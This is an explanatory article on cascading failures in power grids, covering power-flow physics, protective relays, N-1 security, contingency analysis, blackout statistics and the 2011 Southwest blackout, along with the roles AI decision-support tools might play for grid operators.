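# AI Decision Support for Power Grid Operators During Cascading Failures

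## How can one failure black out a whole region?

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers over a network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations. Parts of the grid fail often, usually without cutting power to customers. Occasionally, though, one loss overloads other equipment, which then disconnects too, and the outage spreads across a region within minutes. Engineers call this a cascading failure, a sequence of outages in which each loss helps cause the next.

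On 8 September 2011, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line in Arizona set off a cascade that in 11 minutes cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, Mexico. These figures come from a joint inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards (FERC and NERC, 2012). A "customer" is one electricity meter, so the number of people who lost power was higher.

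Control-room operators might stop such a sequence, using software that measures the grid and simulates what could go wrong. Grid companies now want to add AI to that software. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff "real-time insights and recommendations" so that they can decide faster in critical moments. How much such tools can help depends on how a blackout unfolds, which in turn depends on how power moves through the grid.

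### How power moves when a line trips

Electricity flows along every available path between generators and customers, dividing among them in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition each path offers to alternating current. Devices that can steer it down a chosen line cost too much for general use, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official report on the 2003 blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the two countries.

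Suppose 300 megawatts flow between two cities over two lines, and the first line has half the impedance of the second, so it carries 200 megawatts and the second carries 100. If the first line trips (disconnects), all 300 megawatts move to the second at once, tripling its load without any action by an operator.

A power grid has thousands of paths, so when a line trips, the power it was carrying may shift to distant equipment owned by another company. In 2003, after lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped and cut the direct routes from the west, power surged the other way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, to reach customers in eastern Michigan and northern Ohio.

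Operators change the flows mainly by redispatch, which means raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. Generators take minutes to respond, but flows shift within a fraction of a second after a failure, so the failure can spread before redispatch takes effect.

### Overheating, voltage collapse and frequency collapse

Thermal overload is the slowest of the dangers. Current heats a line, the hot metal stretches, and the line sags. If it sags far enough, electricity jumps to a tree or another object below, and the short circuit takes the line out of service. Its flow then shifts to other lines. Equipment usually has two ratings, one for normal operation and a higher one for emergencies, and the gap between them gives operators some time to reduce the flow.

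Voltage collapse involves a shortage of reactive power, which maintains voltage and builds the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and power lines. Alternating-current equipment needs it in addition to the real power that does useful work. Reactive power is hard to send over heavily loaded lines because they consume a lot of it. When an outage pushes extra flow onto the remaining lines, they consume more reactive power where voltage is already low. Voltage then drops further, so the lines must carry more current to deliver the same power, and the extra current consumes still more reactive power. Past a certain point the voltage drop becomes uncontrollable, and automatic devices start to disconnect customers or generators.

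Voltage can also rise out of control. That happened on 28 April 2025, when continental Spain and Portugal lost all power after fast rises in voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections. ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, set up an expert panel on the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) presents the panel's findings and describes the event as the first of its kind. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

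Frequency collapse comes from a shortage of generation. All the generators in a connected grid turn in step, at 60 cycles per second in North America, and they slow down when customers draw more power than the generators supply. If the frequency falls too far, vibration can damage turbine blades. Generators disconnect to prevent this, which deepens the shortage. The standard remedy is automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied.

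This kind of collapse often happens late in a blackout, after line trips have split the grid into islands that must each rely on their own generation. In 2003, the northeastern United States and eastern Ontario became one large island, which had been importing power and did not have enough generation of its own. It broke into smaller islands, some of which lost power, while most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces balanced generation with demand and kept their supply.

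### How protective equipment spreads an outage

A relay automatically disconnects equipment when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. Grids need relays because a short circuit would otherwise destroy lines and transformers. The most common type on transmission lines, the impedance relay, divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply and the relay disconnects the line.

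Each impedance relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and trips after a longer delay, as a backup in case other protection fails. But a healthy line also has high current and low voltage when it is badly overloaded and the grid's voltage is sagging. The ratio of voltage to current can then fall into the zone 3 range and stay there until the relay trips the healthy line. Its flow shifts to neighbouring lines that are already under strain.

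The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that many key lines tripped in this way within less than five minutes in 2003, and that the trips widened the blackout and sped it up. The relays worked as set, but the settings for lines, generators and load shedding had never been intended to limit a cascade, and nobody had coordinated them to do so.

Lines in northeastern Ohio began to fail at 15:05 that afternoon. The investigators put the last chance to avert the cascade at 16:05:57, when one more important line tripped. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline. The investigators wrote that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started". On their account, operators had about an hour to act and no useful time after that, which limits when a tool meant to help them can be of use. Automatic load shedding, however, is fast enough to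 work during a cascade, and distance and dense high-voltage networks also help to absorb the disturbance.

### Who watches the grid, and with what

In North America, a transmission operator runs the transmission network in one area and has the authority to take corrective action there. A reliability coordinator monitors several operators' areas and can order them to act. FERC and NERC counted 53 transmission operators in the western grid, all under a single reliability coordinator. The coordinator's wider view matters because when one operator loses a line, the power shifts to other paths and can overload a transformer that may be run by a different company in another state.

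Grid operators get their information through a chain of systems. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings measurements and alarms from substations to the control room and carries commands back. Because the measurements have gaps and errors, a second program, the state estimator, uses them to compute the most likely current state of the whole grid. Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) uses that estimate to simulate contingencies, which are unexpected losses of grid elements such as lines, transformers or generators. It repeatedly simulates the loss of each element on a list and reports the overloads and voltage violations that would follow.

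Each step in this process depends on the one before. If a measurement is wrong, or the model leaves out a neighbour's line, the state estimate may be wrong too. In that case, real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) tests a grid that differs from the real one, but its results look as orderly as usual. Operators need the whole process to give them situational awareness, which means knowing the present state of the system, understanding it, and foreseeing what may come next.

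Some automation acts without the operators. A remedial action scheme disconnects generators, lines or load when set conditions occur, such as a particular line opening while it carries more than a certain flow. Engineers program the response in advance, and it happens far faster than a person could act, but the scheme fits only the situations its designers studied.

### The rule about the next failure

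The main defence against cascades is N-1 security. A grid is N-1 secure if it can lose any single element without instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading, and NERC's mandatory standards require operators to maintain this security. Operators therefore run lines below capacity to leave room for the extra flow they would carry if another line tripped. They may also have to take pre-contingency action, such as starting a generator that is not otherwise needed to meet the day's demand. Post-contingency action, taken after a failure, is cheaper but safe only if operators will have time to act. If a transformer's relay is set to trip just above the transformer's emergency rating, they have almost no time to relieve an overload.

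A grid that has survived one contingency may not survive another, so operators have at most 30 minutes to identify the new worst case and adjust the system to withstand it. (A few areas, such as some dense cities, keep enough margin to lose two elements at once.) A second failure in that time is usually unlikely, but the rule assumes that the grid was N-1 secure to begin with. FERC and NERC concluded that it was not in 2011, when the entire blackout took little more than a third of the time that the rule allows.

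### Tight coupling and complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* sorts systems by two properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, steps run in a fixed order and cannot wait, there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. In an interactively complex system, seemingly unrelated parts affect one another through feedback loops and shared connections, and operators must infer what is happening from indirect signs. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways no one foresaw, and tight coupling lets the combined failure continue before anyone can contain it.

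The grid is both complex and tightly coupled. Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that the coupling is tight because generators must produce electricity at the moment people use it. The coupling is looser on a mild night, when many power plants are idle and one generator can easily replace another, than on a hot afternoon, when there may be no spare plant in the right place. The zone 3 relays of 2003 illustrate the complexity, since they were safety devices that became part of the failure. Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that redundancies and safety devices may do more harm than good. The same concern applies to AI when it is proposed as a safety device.

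The great blackouts were probably not "normal accidents" in Perrow's strict sense. He reserves the term for accidents in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, and he excludes Chernobyl and Bhopal. Investigators of the 2003 blackout found a series of violations of reliability requirements, so it probably doesn't qualify either. Still, the two properties he identified, tight coupling and complexity, describe the operators' predicament. Because the grid is tightly coupled, decisions must be made quickly from a centre that can view the whole system, but because it is complex, they also need the judgement of the people closest to the equipment. Perrow knew of no clear way to have both.

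Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They point to organisations that run hazardous systems with few serious failures, and credit training, learning from experience and attention to safety at every level. In *High Reliability Management*, an in-depth study of a large electricity grid, Roe and Schulman stress the role of skilled professionals who keep the grid's performance steady in unexpected conditions.

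### Three roles for AI

An AI tool could show operators the state of the grid. It might rank alarms, forecast flows for the next hour, or warn that losing a certain line would now be dangerous. It could instead recommend an action, such as raising one generator's output by 200 megawatts and lowering another's. Or it could open a circuit breaker or shed load without anyone's approval. The first two uses are decision support, because a person still decides, and the third is called closed-loop control.

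These categories overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. A tool that ranks alarms already influences where an operator looks, and an operator who has twenty seconds to judge a recommendation is hardly making a decision.

Speed is the obvious reason to let a machine act. In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, Schulman (2015) drew on research in the control room of California's grid operator and argued that the speed of action should match both the need and the speed of judgement. Where human judgement is too slow, that can mean fast automatic action to reach safety. Elsewhere it can mean slowing a process down so that operators can follow it. In Schulman's view, automation is most likely to improve reliability when there are few variables to control, feedback is quick and conditions vary little. It is riskier when there are many variables, conditions change and predicting what the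 system will do takes experience. A relay on a single line is close to the favourable case, while redispatch across a stressed region looks much more like the risky one.

California had already experienced this with software far simpler than today's AI. In 2004 its grid operator introduced a program that searched for the cheapest way to balance supply and demand and issued new instructions to generators every five minutes. Early on it made an obvious error, dispatching 5 million megawatts, more than five times North America's generating capacity at the time. Later errors were harder to detect, and Schulman reports that operators could no longer understand the logic behind some of the instructions. They began entering biased demand forecasts to get the dispatch they wanted. One operator complained that a later, more comprehensive system "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", leaving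 only the reserves to draw on.

In Perrow's terms, that software had tightened the coupling. On ordinary days, it had used up slack that operators would need when a line tripped. The effect of a tool therefore can't be judged from the emergency alone. Operators have hours before the first failure when they can still rearrange the grid at leisure, then perhaps some minutes after it, and finally seconds in which equipment disconnects faster than anyone can read the alarms. At which of these stages does it help to have AI show information, recommend actions or act on its own, and at which does it do harm?

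## How do operators test whether the grid would survive the next failure?

Operators test the grid with real-time contingency analysis (RTCA), which starts from the state estimator's result. An AI tool that ranks the RTCA alarms or recommends a redispatch would normally start from the same estimate, so an error in that estimate would affect both the tool and the operator.

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, the standard on operators' duties, requires such an assessment at least once every 30 minutes. Many control rooms run one every few minutes. The 2011 blackout lasted 11 minutes, so it could have begun and ended between two assessments half an hour apart.

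### Estimating the present state

SCADA collects voltages, power flows and circuit breaker positions every few seconds. Some meters drift, some communication links fail, and the readings do not all come from the same instant, so the state estimator calculates the grid state that best fits all the readings. This state consists of the magnitude and phase angle of the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, transformers or generators connect. The phase angle measures how far the alternating voltage at that point leads or lags the voltage at a reference point. The estimator can use these values to calculate the flow on every line, including lines without meters.

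The usual method is weighted least squares. The program chooses the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the reading from meter i, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the grid is in state x, σᵢ is the meter's typical error, and Σᵢ means the sum over all meters. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more influence.

Suppose three parallel lines, A, B and C, connect two cities. Line A has a reactance of 0.1, and B and C have 0.2 each. (Reactance makes up most of a high-voltage line's impedance, and engineers express it as a ratio to a standard value.) Line A therefore carries half of the total power, and B and C carry a quarter each. Equally accurate meters on A, B and C read 505, 248 and 251 megawatts (MW). No total matches all three readings, but 1,006 MW comes closest.

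Now suppose B's meter sticks at 150 MW. The best fit drops to 941 MW and misses the readings by 35 MW on A, 85 MW on B and 16 MW on C. Bad-data detection compares each miss with the size that ordinary meter error would produce, discards the reading that stands out most, and recalculates the estimate. Here it discards B's reading, and the estimate returns to 1,009 MW. This works only where the grid has more meters than the minimum needed for the estimate.

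A wrong breaker position in the model can distort the estimate more than a bad meter. Suppose line C is open, so that 1,000 MW flows over A and B as 667 and 333 MW, but the model still shows C in service. C's meter correctly reads zero, but that reading fits the faulty model worst, so the program discards it. The other two readings then fit a total of 1,333 MW exactly, including 333 MW on C. In a real grid, meters on generators and substations would usually reveal that the total is a third too high. Where such readings are sparse, as they often are at the edge of a neighbour's network, the error can go undetected.

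The equations for a real grid are nonlinear, so the estimator starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the corrections become negligible. Sometimes they never do. The estimator has then failed to converge, and RTCA has no valid starting point. This is more likely when the model differs greatly from the grid, so the risk is higher after several unexpected outages.

NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), a guide to meeting the 30-minute requirement, describes fallbacks for a transmission operator whose tools stop solving. The operator can rely on the reliability coordinator's tools, if those represent the local network well enough, or run a separate study from recent data. If all the data disappear, staff can go to key substations and report what they find. All of these fallbacks take longer than an automatic run, and the coordinator's tools can help only if the same fault has not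 disabled them too.

### Simulating each loss

The next step is to list the contingencies, which are the failures to simulate. NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in force since April 2024, requires the list to include the loss of any single generator, transmission circuit, transformer or shunt device (equipment that supplies or absorbs reactive power), and of one pole of a direct-current link. Reliability coordinators can add combinations of these losses. Each entry should match what would disconnect, so if one fault at a substation opens two lines, the simulation should remove both.

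For every entry, RTCA takes the elements out of the model and solves a power flow, a calculation of the voltages and flows that would result. The full version, the AC power flow, needs repeated correction like the state estimator. Where speed matters, engineers often use an approximation called the DC power flow. (It involves no direct current; the name comes from the form of the equations.) It assumes that voltages stay near their normal values, that resistance is negligible and that neighbouring buses differ little in phase angle. The flow from bus i to bus j is then

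Fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the phase angles at the two buses, in radians, and xᵢⱼ is the reactance of the line between them. The power that enters each bus must also leave it:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢ is generation minus demand at bus i, and the sum runs over every bus j with a direct line to i. In the three-line example, with 1,000 MW as the unit of power, if the two cities' angles differ by δ, the total flow is δ/0.1 + δ/0.2 + δ/0.2 = 20δ. The total is 1, so δ is 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, and the lines carry 500, 250 and 250 MW.

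Because these equations are linear, a line's flow divides among the other lines in fixed proportions when it trips. The program can calculate those proportions once and reuse them until the network changes:

F′ₘ = Fₘ + Dₘₖ × Fₖ

Fₘ and Fₖ are the flows on lines m and k before k trips, and F′ₘ is the flow on m afterwards. Dₘₖ is the line outage distribution factor, the share of k's flow that moves to m. It follows from the network with every line in service:

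Dₘₖ = Hₘₖ / (1 − Hₖₖ)

Hₘₖ is the share of a power transfer between the two ends of line k that would travel over line m, and Hₖₖ is the share that would travel over k itself. For the loss of A, the share on A is 0.5 and the share on B is 0.25, so the factor is 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Line B takes on half of A's 500 MW, or 250 MW, and ends up carrying 500 MW. If Hₖₖ equals 1, line k is the only route between its ends, so losing it would split the grid in two, and the formula divides by zero.

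The DC approximation leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it can't reveal an approaching voltage collapse. As a compromise, operators commonly screen the whole list of possible failures with distribution factors, then run the full AC power flow on the cases that look worst.

### A secure-looking grid that fails the test

Suppose the emergency ratings of lines A, B and C are 660, 450 and 450 MW. At a total of 1,000 MW, no line is overloaded, but losing any one of them would overload at least one of the others.

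| Line lost | Flow on A | Flow on B | Flow on C | Heaviest loading, as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 MW | 250 MW | 250 MW | A, 76% |
| A | – | 500 MW | 500 MW | B and C, 111% |
| B | 667 MW | – | 333 MW | A, 101% |
| C | 667 MW | 333 MW | – | A, 101% |

RTCA would rank the loss of A first because it causes the largest overload. After the loss of A, lines B and C each carry half of the total transfer. That half must not exceed 450 MW, so the total can be at most 900 MW. After the loss of B or C, line A carries two thirds of the total, which must not exceed 660 MW, so the total can be at most 990 MW. The grid is therefore N-1 secure up to 900 MW, the lower of the two limits.

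Operators can restore security by lowering generation in the sending city by 100 MW and raising it in the receiving city by the same amount. In a network with many paths, only part of the shifted power relieves the line at risk. If a fifth of it would have used that line, operators must shift 500 MW to take 100 MW off the line. The best pair of generators may also belong to different companies or lie in different operators' areas.

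The violations then appear as alarms, alongside the alarms from every other system in the control room. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) noted that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms. They also found few links between the tools, so staff have to look at each tool's output separately and draw their own conclusions. They identified better alarm handling as one of the opportunities for automation.

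### Which limits count, and for how long

The 900 MW in the example is a system operating limit in the older sense, a single figure for a path. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification*, a white paper by the team that redrafted the rules, describes much confusion over the term and warns against relying on a precalculated figure to cover every requirement. The current definition took effect on 1 April 2024. It covers all equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits for a specified configuration of the grid, according to *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst.

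The secure transfer depends on which lines are in service. If line C is out for maintenance, only A and B remain, and the loss of A would put the whole transfer on B. The secure transfer therefore drops from 900 to 450 MW. If an operator kept to the usual 900 MW, losing A would overload B.

A limit becomes an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) if exceeding it could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages that endanger the wider grid. Each IROL has a maximum time, Tv, of at most 30 minutes, and a NERC standard forbids operators to exceed the limit for longer than Tv. For other limits, the same standard requires operators to start a plan to remove the violation but sets no common deadline for finishing it. The 30-minute rule for returning to N-1 security is therefore strictest where engineers have already identified the danger. Operators must report a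 predicted overload if it lasts more than 30 minutes, or regardless of duration if it has a confirmed risk of cascading.

Thirty minutes can be a short time for the work involved. Suppose the example grid is running at its secure limit of 900 MW when line A trips. Lines B and C now carry 450 MW each, which is their emergency rating, and losing either would put all 900 MW on the other. To make the grid N-1 secure again, operators must halve the transfer to 450 MW. The receiving city therefore needs 450 MW of generation that can start or increase output in time. If it has less, operators may have to shed load, which NERC accepts as a planned manual response only after every other adjustment.

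### Acting before the failure or after it

NERC's white paper illustrates the choice between pre-contingency and post-contingency action with a line that can carry 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure that combines real and reactive power) continuously, 900 for four hours and 950 for 15 minutes. If the line is carrying 500 MVA and RTCA predicts that a contingency elsewhere would push it to 975, above its highest rating, operators must act at once to bring the predicted flow down.

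If the prediction is 925 MVA, operators may wait if they have a plan to reduce the flow to an acceptable level within 15 minutes of the failure. The acceptable level is 800 or 900 MVA, depending on how the owner rates the line, and operators who don't know should assume 800. If no plan is fast enough, they must act before the failure to bring the predicted flow below 900. In both cases the line is carrying little more than half its continuous rating, and a prediction error of less than 3% could make a case that demands immediate action look like one that allows waiting.

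Redispatching as a precaution costs money every hour, and any particular line is unlikely to fail in that hour. But failures are frequent across the whole network, so a policy of waiting is tested often, and nobody can name the line in advance. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) studied 14 years of records from a large North American utility with 614 lines. The average line was among the first to trip in a sequence of outages 0.92 times a year, or roughly one chance in 9,500 in any given hour. Rates for individual lines ranged from zero to 23 a year, and a new sequence began somewhere on the network more than once a day.

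Pre-contingency load shedding is the hardest form of this choice because it cuts off customers to guard against a failure that will probably not happen. The white paper treats it as a last resort for when the next contingency could cause cascading or widespread instability.

### When a relay cuts the time short

Post-contingency action also depends on the relays, which may disconnect equipment well before the time allowed by its emergency rating is up.

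Many overload relays are inverse-time relays, which trip faster the higher the current. One standard curve, known as "very inverse", is

t = 13.5 / (M − 1)

where t is the time to trip in seconds, at a time-multiplier setting of 1, and M is the current divided by the pickup current, the level at which the relay starts timing. At twice the pickup current the relay trips in 13.5 seconds.

Suppose the ratings shown to operators allow 450 MW on B and C for 15 minutes, but the owner has set the pickup at the current that corresponds to 400 MW at normal voltage. A trips while the grid is carrying its supposedly secure 900 MW. B and C then take 450 MW each, so M is 1.125 and their relays trip after 108 seconds. If voltage has also fallen by 10%, the lines need about 11% more current to deliver the same power, so M rises to 1.25 and the time halves to 54 seconds. If one relay trips slightly before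 the other, the last line carries 900 MW, and its relay disconnects it within about 11 seconds, even if its timer has only just started.

With those relays, the secure transfer is below 800 MW, and lower still if voltage may sag. A contingency analysis that compared flows only with the 450 MW ratings would have passed the grid at 900 MW. The danger is practical, as overloaded transformers in California tripped in under 40 seconds in 2011.

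### What the test leaves out

RTCA usually reports an overload and stops there, on the assumption that the remaining equipment stays connected. Under NERC's 2017 guidance, operators should account for the known status of relays and remedial action schemes, but this doesn't cover a setting that somebody entered wrongly years ago without anyone knowing. Even when operators know that protection is degraded, a fault may last longer than assumed in the study, or backup relays may disconnect more equipment than usual.

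Some faults in protection systems stay hidden until another failure exposes them. A defective relay may behave normally for years and then trip a healthy line when a short circuit occurs nearby. The grid then loses two lines, but the matching entry in the contingency list covers the loss of only one.

A shared cause can also produce multiple losses. If lines failed independently, double outages would make up at most 0.2% of initial events. Dobson and colleagues found that they made up 8.4% of recorded initial events, about 40 times as many. The two lines met at a bus in 55% of these double outages, compared with 2% of randomly drawn pairs. The researchers thought one likely cause was the design of substations, where a single fault can disconnect two lines.

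Grid companies can add pairs of lines that meet at a bus to their lists of failures to test. Pairs that do not meet at a bus are harder to foresee, and they were more dangerous. Further outages followed 25% of the initial events with separated lines, compared with 16% of those with connected lines.

A power flow also doesn't model dynamics. It calculates a steady state the grid could settle into after a loss, but generators swing against one another in the seconds after a fault, and some may fall out of step before the grid reaches that state. To check for this, control rooms use separate stability programs or limits that engineers have calculated offline. The offline limits are reliable only when grid conditions are close to those the engineers studied.

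NERC requires transmission operators to obtain data on outside facilities that they have identified as necessary, so each operator has to recognise which of other operators' lines and transformers matter. Distance is a poor guide to which ones do. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), a study of utility records, found that the next outage in a cascade hit a neighbouring line in only about a sixth of cases and involved a non-neighbouring line in over half.

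Testing every combination of losses would avoid some of these gaps, but the number of combinations grows too fast. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. At 10 milliseconds per case, testing the single losses takes 100 seconds, the pairs about 6 days and the triples about 53 years. With a thousand processors, the pairs would take about eight minutes and the triples 19 days. Machine-learning replacements for the power-flow solver could shorten each case further, but large cascades involve far more than three outages.

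Even with a complete list of dangerous pairs, operators would have to decide what to do about them. To survive the loss of any two lines, the three-line grid could carry at most 450 MW, half of what N-1 security allows. Few grid companies could accept that limit every day, so they run their grids in states where some combinations of outages would cause a blackout. It therefore matters how likely one outage is to lead to many.

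### Cascades as a branching process

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues approached this question without trying to predict which lines would fail. Their model is a branching process, of the kind that researchers also use for epidemics. Each outage causes a random number of further outages in the next stage, with an average of λ (lambda). Those outages cause others in turn, and the cascade ends when a stage produces none. One initial outage leads on average to λ outages in the next stage, λ² in the one after, and so on, so the expected total, including the first, is

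1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ), for λ below 1.

The expected total is about 1.4 outages if λ is 0.3, 4 if it is 0.75, and 10 if it is 0.9. When λ reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade can in principle continue until every line is out.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, estimated λ from 8,864 automatic line outages in ten years of one utility's records. They grouped the outages by timing alone. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute started a new stage within it. This gave 5,227 "cascades", most of which were a single outage or a few together with no loss of supply. The average λ was 0.29.

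λ starts below that average and rises steeply as a cascade continues. The 6,254 outages in the initial stage led to 1,143 in the next, a λ of 0.18. λ then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at around 0.75. With these values, the model closely matched the recorded distribution of total outages. Intervening early therefore prevents more outages. On these figures, halving λ at the first step alone would halve the expected number of further outages, while halving it only at the fourth step would cut them by about an eighth.

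In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) counted the stages in 6,687 cascades from a longer record and found that the probability of exactly k stages is proportional to 1/kˢ, with s close to 3. On the fitted curve, a cascade has about a 17% chance of continuing after its first stage, 38% after its second and 52% after its third. The probability of ten or more stages was about 0.5% overall, but 1.0% in the afternoon peak and 3.7% during storms.

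Operators may have time to act between the early stages of a cascade. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, cite typical intervals of 10 to 20 minutes in recorded outages and argue that fast decision-making tools could use this time. That figure depends partly on how researchers group the data, since they exclude intervals under a minute or over an hour. Large blackouts can also speed up sharply at the end, as the 2003 blackout did.

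The estimates of λ also need caution, because timing alone does not establish that one outage caused another. Dobson and colleagues found a λ of 0.55 in weather-related cascades and 0.13 in the rest, but a storm can knock down several lines independently within an hour, and the method counts them as one cascade. The model also leaves out the physics. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) contrasts it with simulations that include the network's layout, its power flows and the operators' response. An operator cannot use λ to choose which generator to redispatch, because it measures how readily outages spread on average over years of good and bad days.

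### Why very large blackouts keep happening

If λ grows as a cascade goes on, long cascades should be more common than if λ stayed constant, and records of blackout sizes show a similar pattern. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed the blackouts reported to NERC from 1984 to 2006. They found that the distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail. The probability of a blackout larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α, with α close to 1, so doubling x only about halves the probability.

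In the western grid, the average blackout above 100 MW cut off about 1,500 MW of demand. One blackout within those 22 years reached 30,390 MW. If sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, only about one blackout in 500 million would exceed 30,000 MW. At the recorded rates, a blackout of more than 10,000 MW would occur there about once every 11 years.

Carreras and colleagues also compared the risk from large and medium blackouts, defining risk as probability times cost. If cost rises somewhat faster than size, as they thought likely, blackouts above 1,000 MW carried more than ten times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is proportional to size, the ratio is a little under three. However, the data end before NERC's standards became mandatory in 2007. The researchers warned that some measures against small blackouts can eventually make large ones more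 likely.

Researchers broadly accept the heavy tail but disagree about its cause. Carreras and colleagues connect it with self-organised criticality, the idea that a system drifts towards a state in which a small disturbance can have effects of any size. In a grid, growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts upgrades. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned this explanation because the times between blackouts did not follow the pattern they expected from it and the number of blackouts varied with the season. Carreras and colleagues replied that a slowly changing rate of random triggers explains the waiting times, and that the timing of triggers reveals little about how the grid responds to them. Their reply removes one objection to self-organised criticality but does not prove that it causes the heavy tail.

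Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, which makes it hard to judge whether a new control-room tool has made a grid safer. Carreras and colleagues calculated that even a ten-year average of western blackout sizes would fall within 500 MW of the true mean only slightly more than half the time. A company that compared its average blackout size before and after installing an AI tool could wait decades for a clear answer. The spread of ordinary line outages can be measured much sooner. Dobson estimated that about 1,000 cascades, most of them harmless, are enough for a useful measurement, and the utility in that study recorded that many in roughly two years.

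## What happened in the Southwest blackout of 2011?

Investigators from FERC and NERC established much of what operators saw, believed and did during the cascading blackout of 8 September 2011, information that statistics on thousands of outages leave out. They visited control rooms, interviewed staff and collected more than 20 gigabytes of data. They found that over 100 notable events had occurred in less than 11 minutes. Because the utilities' clocks disagreed, they used measuring instruments synchronised by GPS to put the events in order.

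### Three routes to San Diego

San Diego imports much of its power. *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, a FERC engineer's presentation (Mirheydar, 2012), includes a simplified map showing three parallel routes into the area.

The southern route is a 500-kilovolt corridor from Arizona that runs mostly along the Mexican border. The utility Arizona Public Service (APS) owns one segment, the Hassayampa–North Gila line. The northern route, called Path 44, consists of five 230-kilovolt lines that run south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, operated Path 44.

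The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in the Californian desert, and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency, have lower-voltage networks between these two. The district's main link to San Diego's network is a 230-kilovolt line called the S Line. San Diego's network supplies part of the demand in Baja California, where the utility is CFE, Mexico's state electricity company.

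The temperature in the irrigation district reached 115°F (46°C) that day, and demand was close to its summer peak. But utilities had already begun their autumn maintenance, so more than 600 megawatts (MW) of generation in Baja California was out of service, along with two 230-kilovolt lines near San Diego. No major route looked overloaded. The Hassayampa–North Gila line was at 78% of its limit and Path 44 at 59%. At Coachella Valley, two transformers that link the irrigation district's 92-kilovolt network to the 230-kilovolt grid were at 83% of their normal rating. The Hassayampa–North Gila line had tripped several times before, most recently on 7 July, without causing a cascade.

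### A time written on the wrong line

At 13:57, protective equipment at APS's North Gila substation bypassed a bank of series capacitors, which let a long line carry more power. APS sent a technician to isolate the bank. He had switched capacitor banks about a dozen times before. He and the control-room operator had the same written list of steps. The operator read out steps 6 to 16, and the technician repeated each one and marked it as his to perform.

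He completed step 6. Distracted by the search for a maintenance crew to attach safety grounds for a later step, he wrote the completion time for step 6 on the line for step 8. After several minutes of conversations about the crew, he looked back at the list and went on to step 9. He had skipped step 8, which would have closed a switch to give the line's current a path around the capacitors. Without that path, current was still flowing through the disconnect switch when he began to crank it open by hand.

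An arc formed across the opening switch. The technician could not reverse the gearing, so he stayed under the arcing 500-kilovolt equipment and kept cranking, hoping that a wider gap would break the arc. Instead, the arcs grew until those on two of the line's three phases touched. Relays detected the short circuit and disconnected the line 43 milliseconds later, at 15:27:39.

The relays had worked correctly, and APS had followed a sensible checking procedure. But because the read-back took place before the work began, it could confirm that the technician understood the steps but not that he carried them out in order.

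### The first 40 seconds

The line was carrying 1,391 MW when it tripped. About 77% of that power moved to Path 44, according to NASPI's *Pacific Southwest Disturbance* (2012), a presentation to an industry group on grid measurement. Flow on Path 44 rose by more than 80%, from 1,293 to 2,362 MW. The rest of the power from the tripped line went through the networks of the irrigation district and the federal agency.

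The district's share was small compared with the total, but it immediately raised the loading on the two Coachella Valley transformers to 130% of their normal rating. Their inverse-time overload relays were set to trip at about 127%. One transformer tripped after 37.5 seconds and the other 0.7 seconds later.

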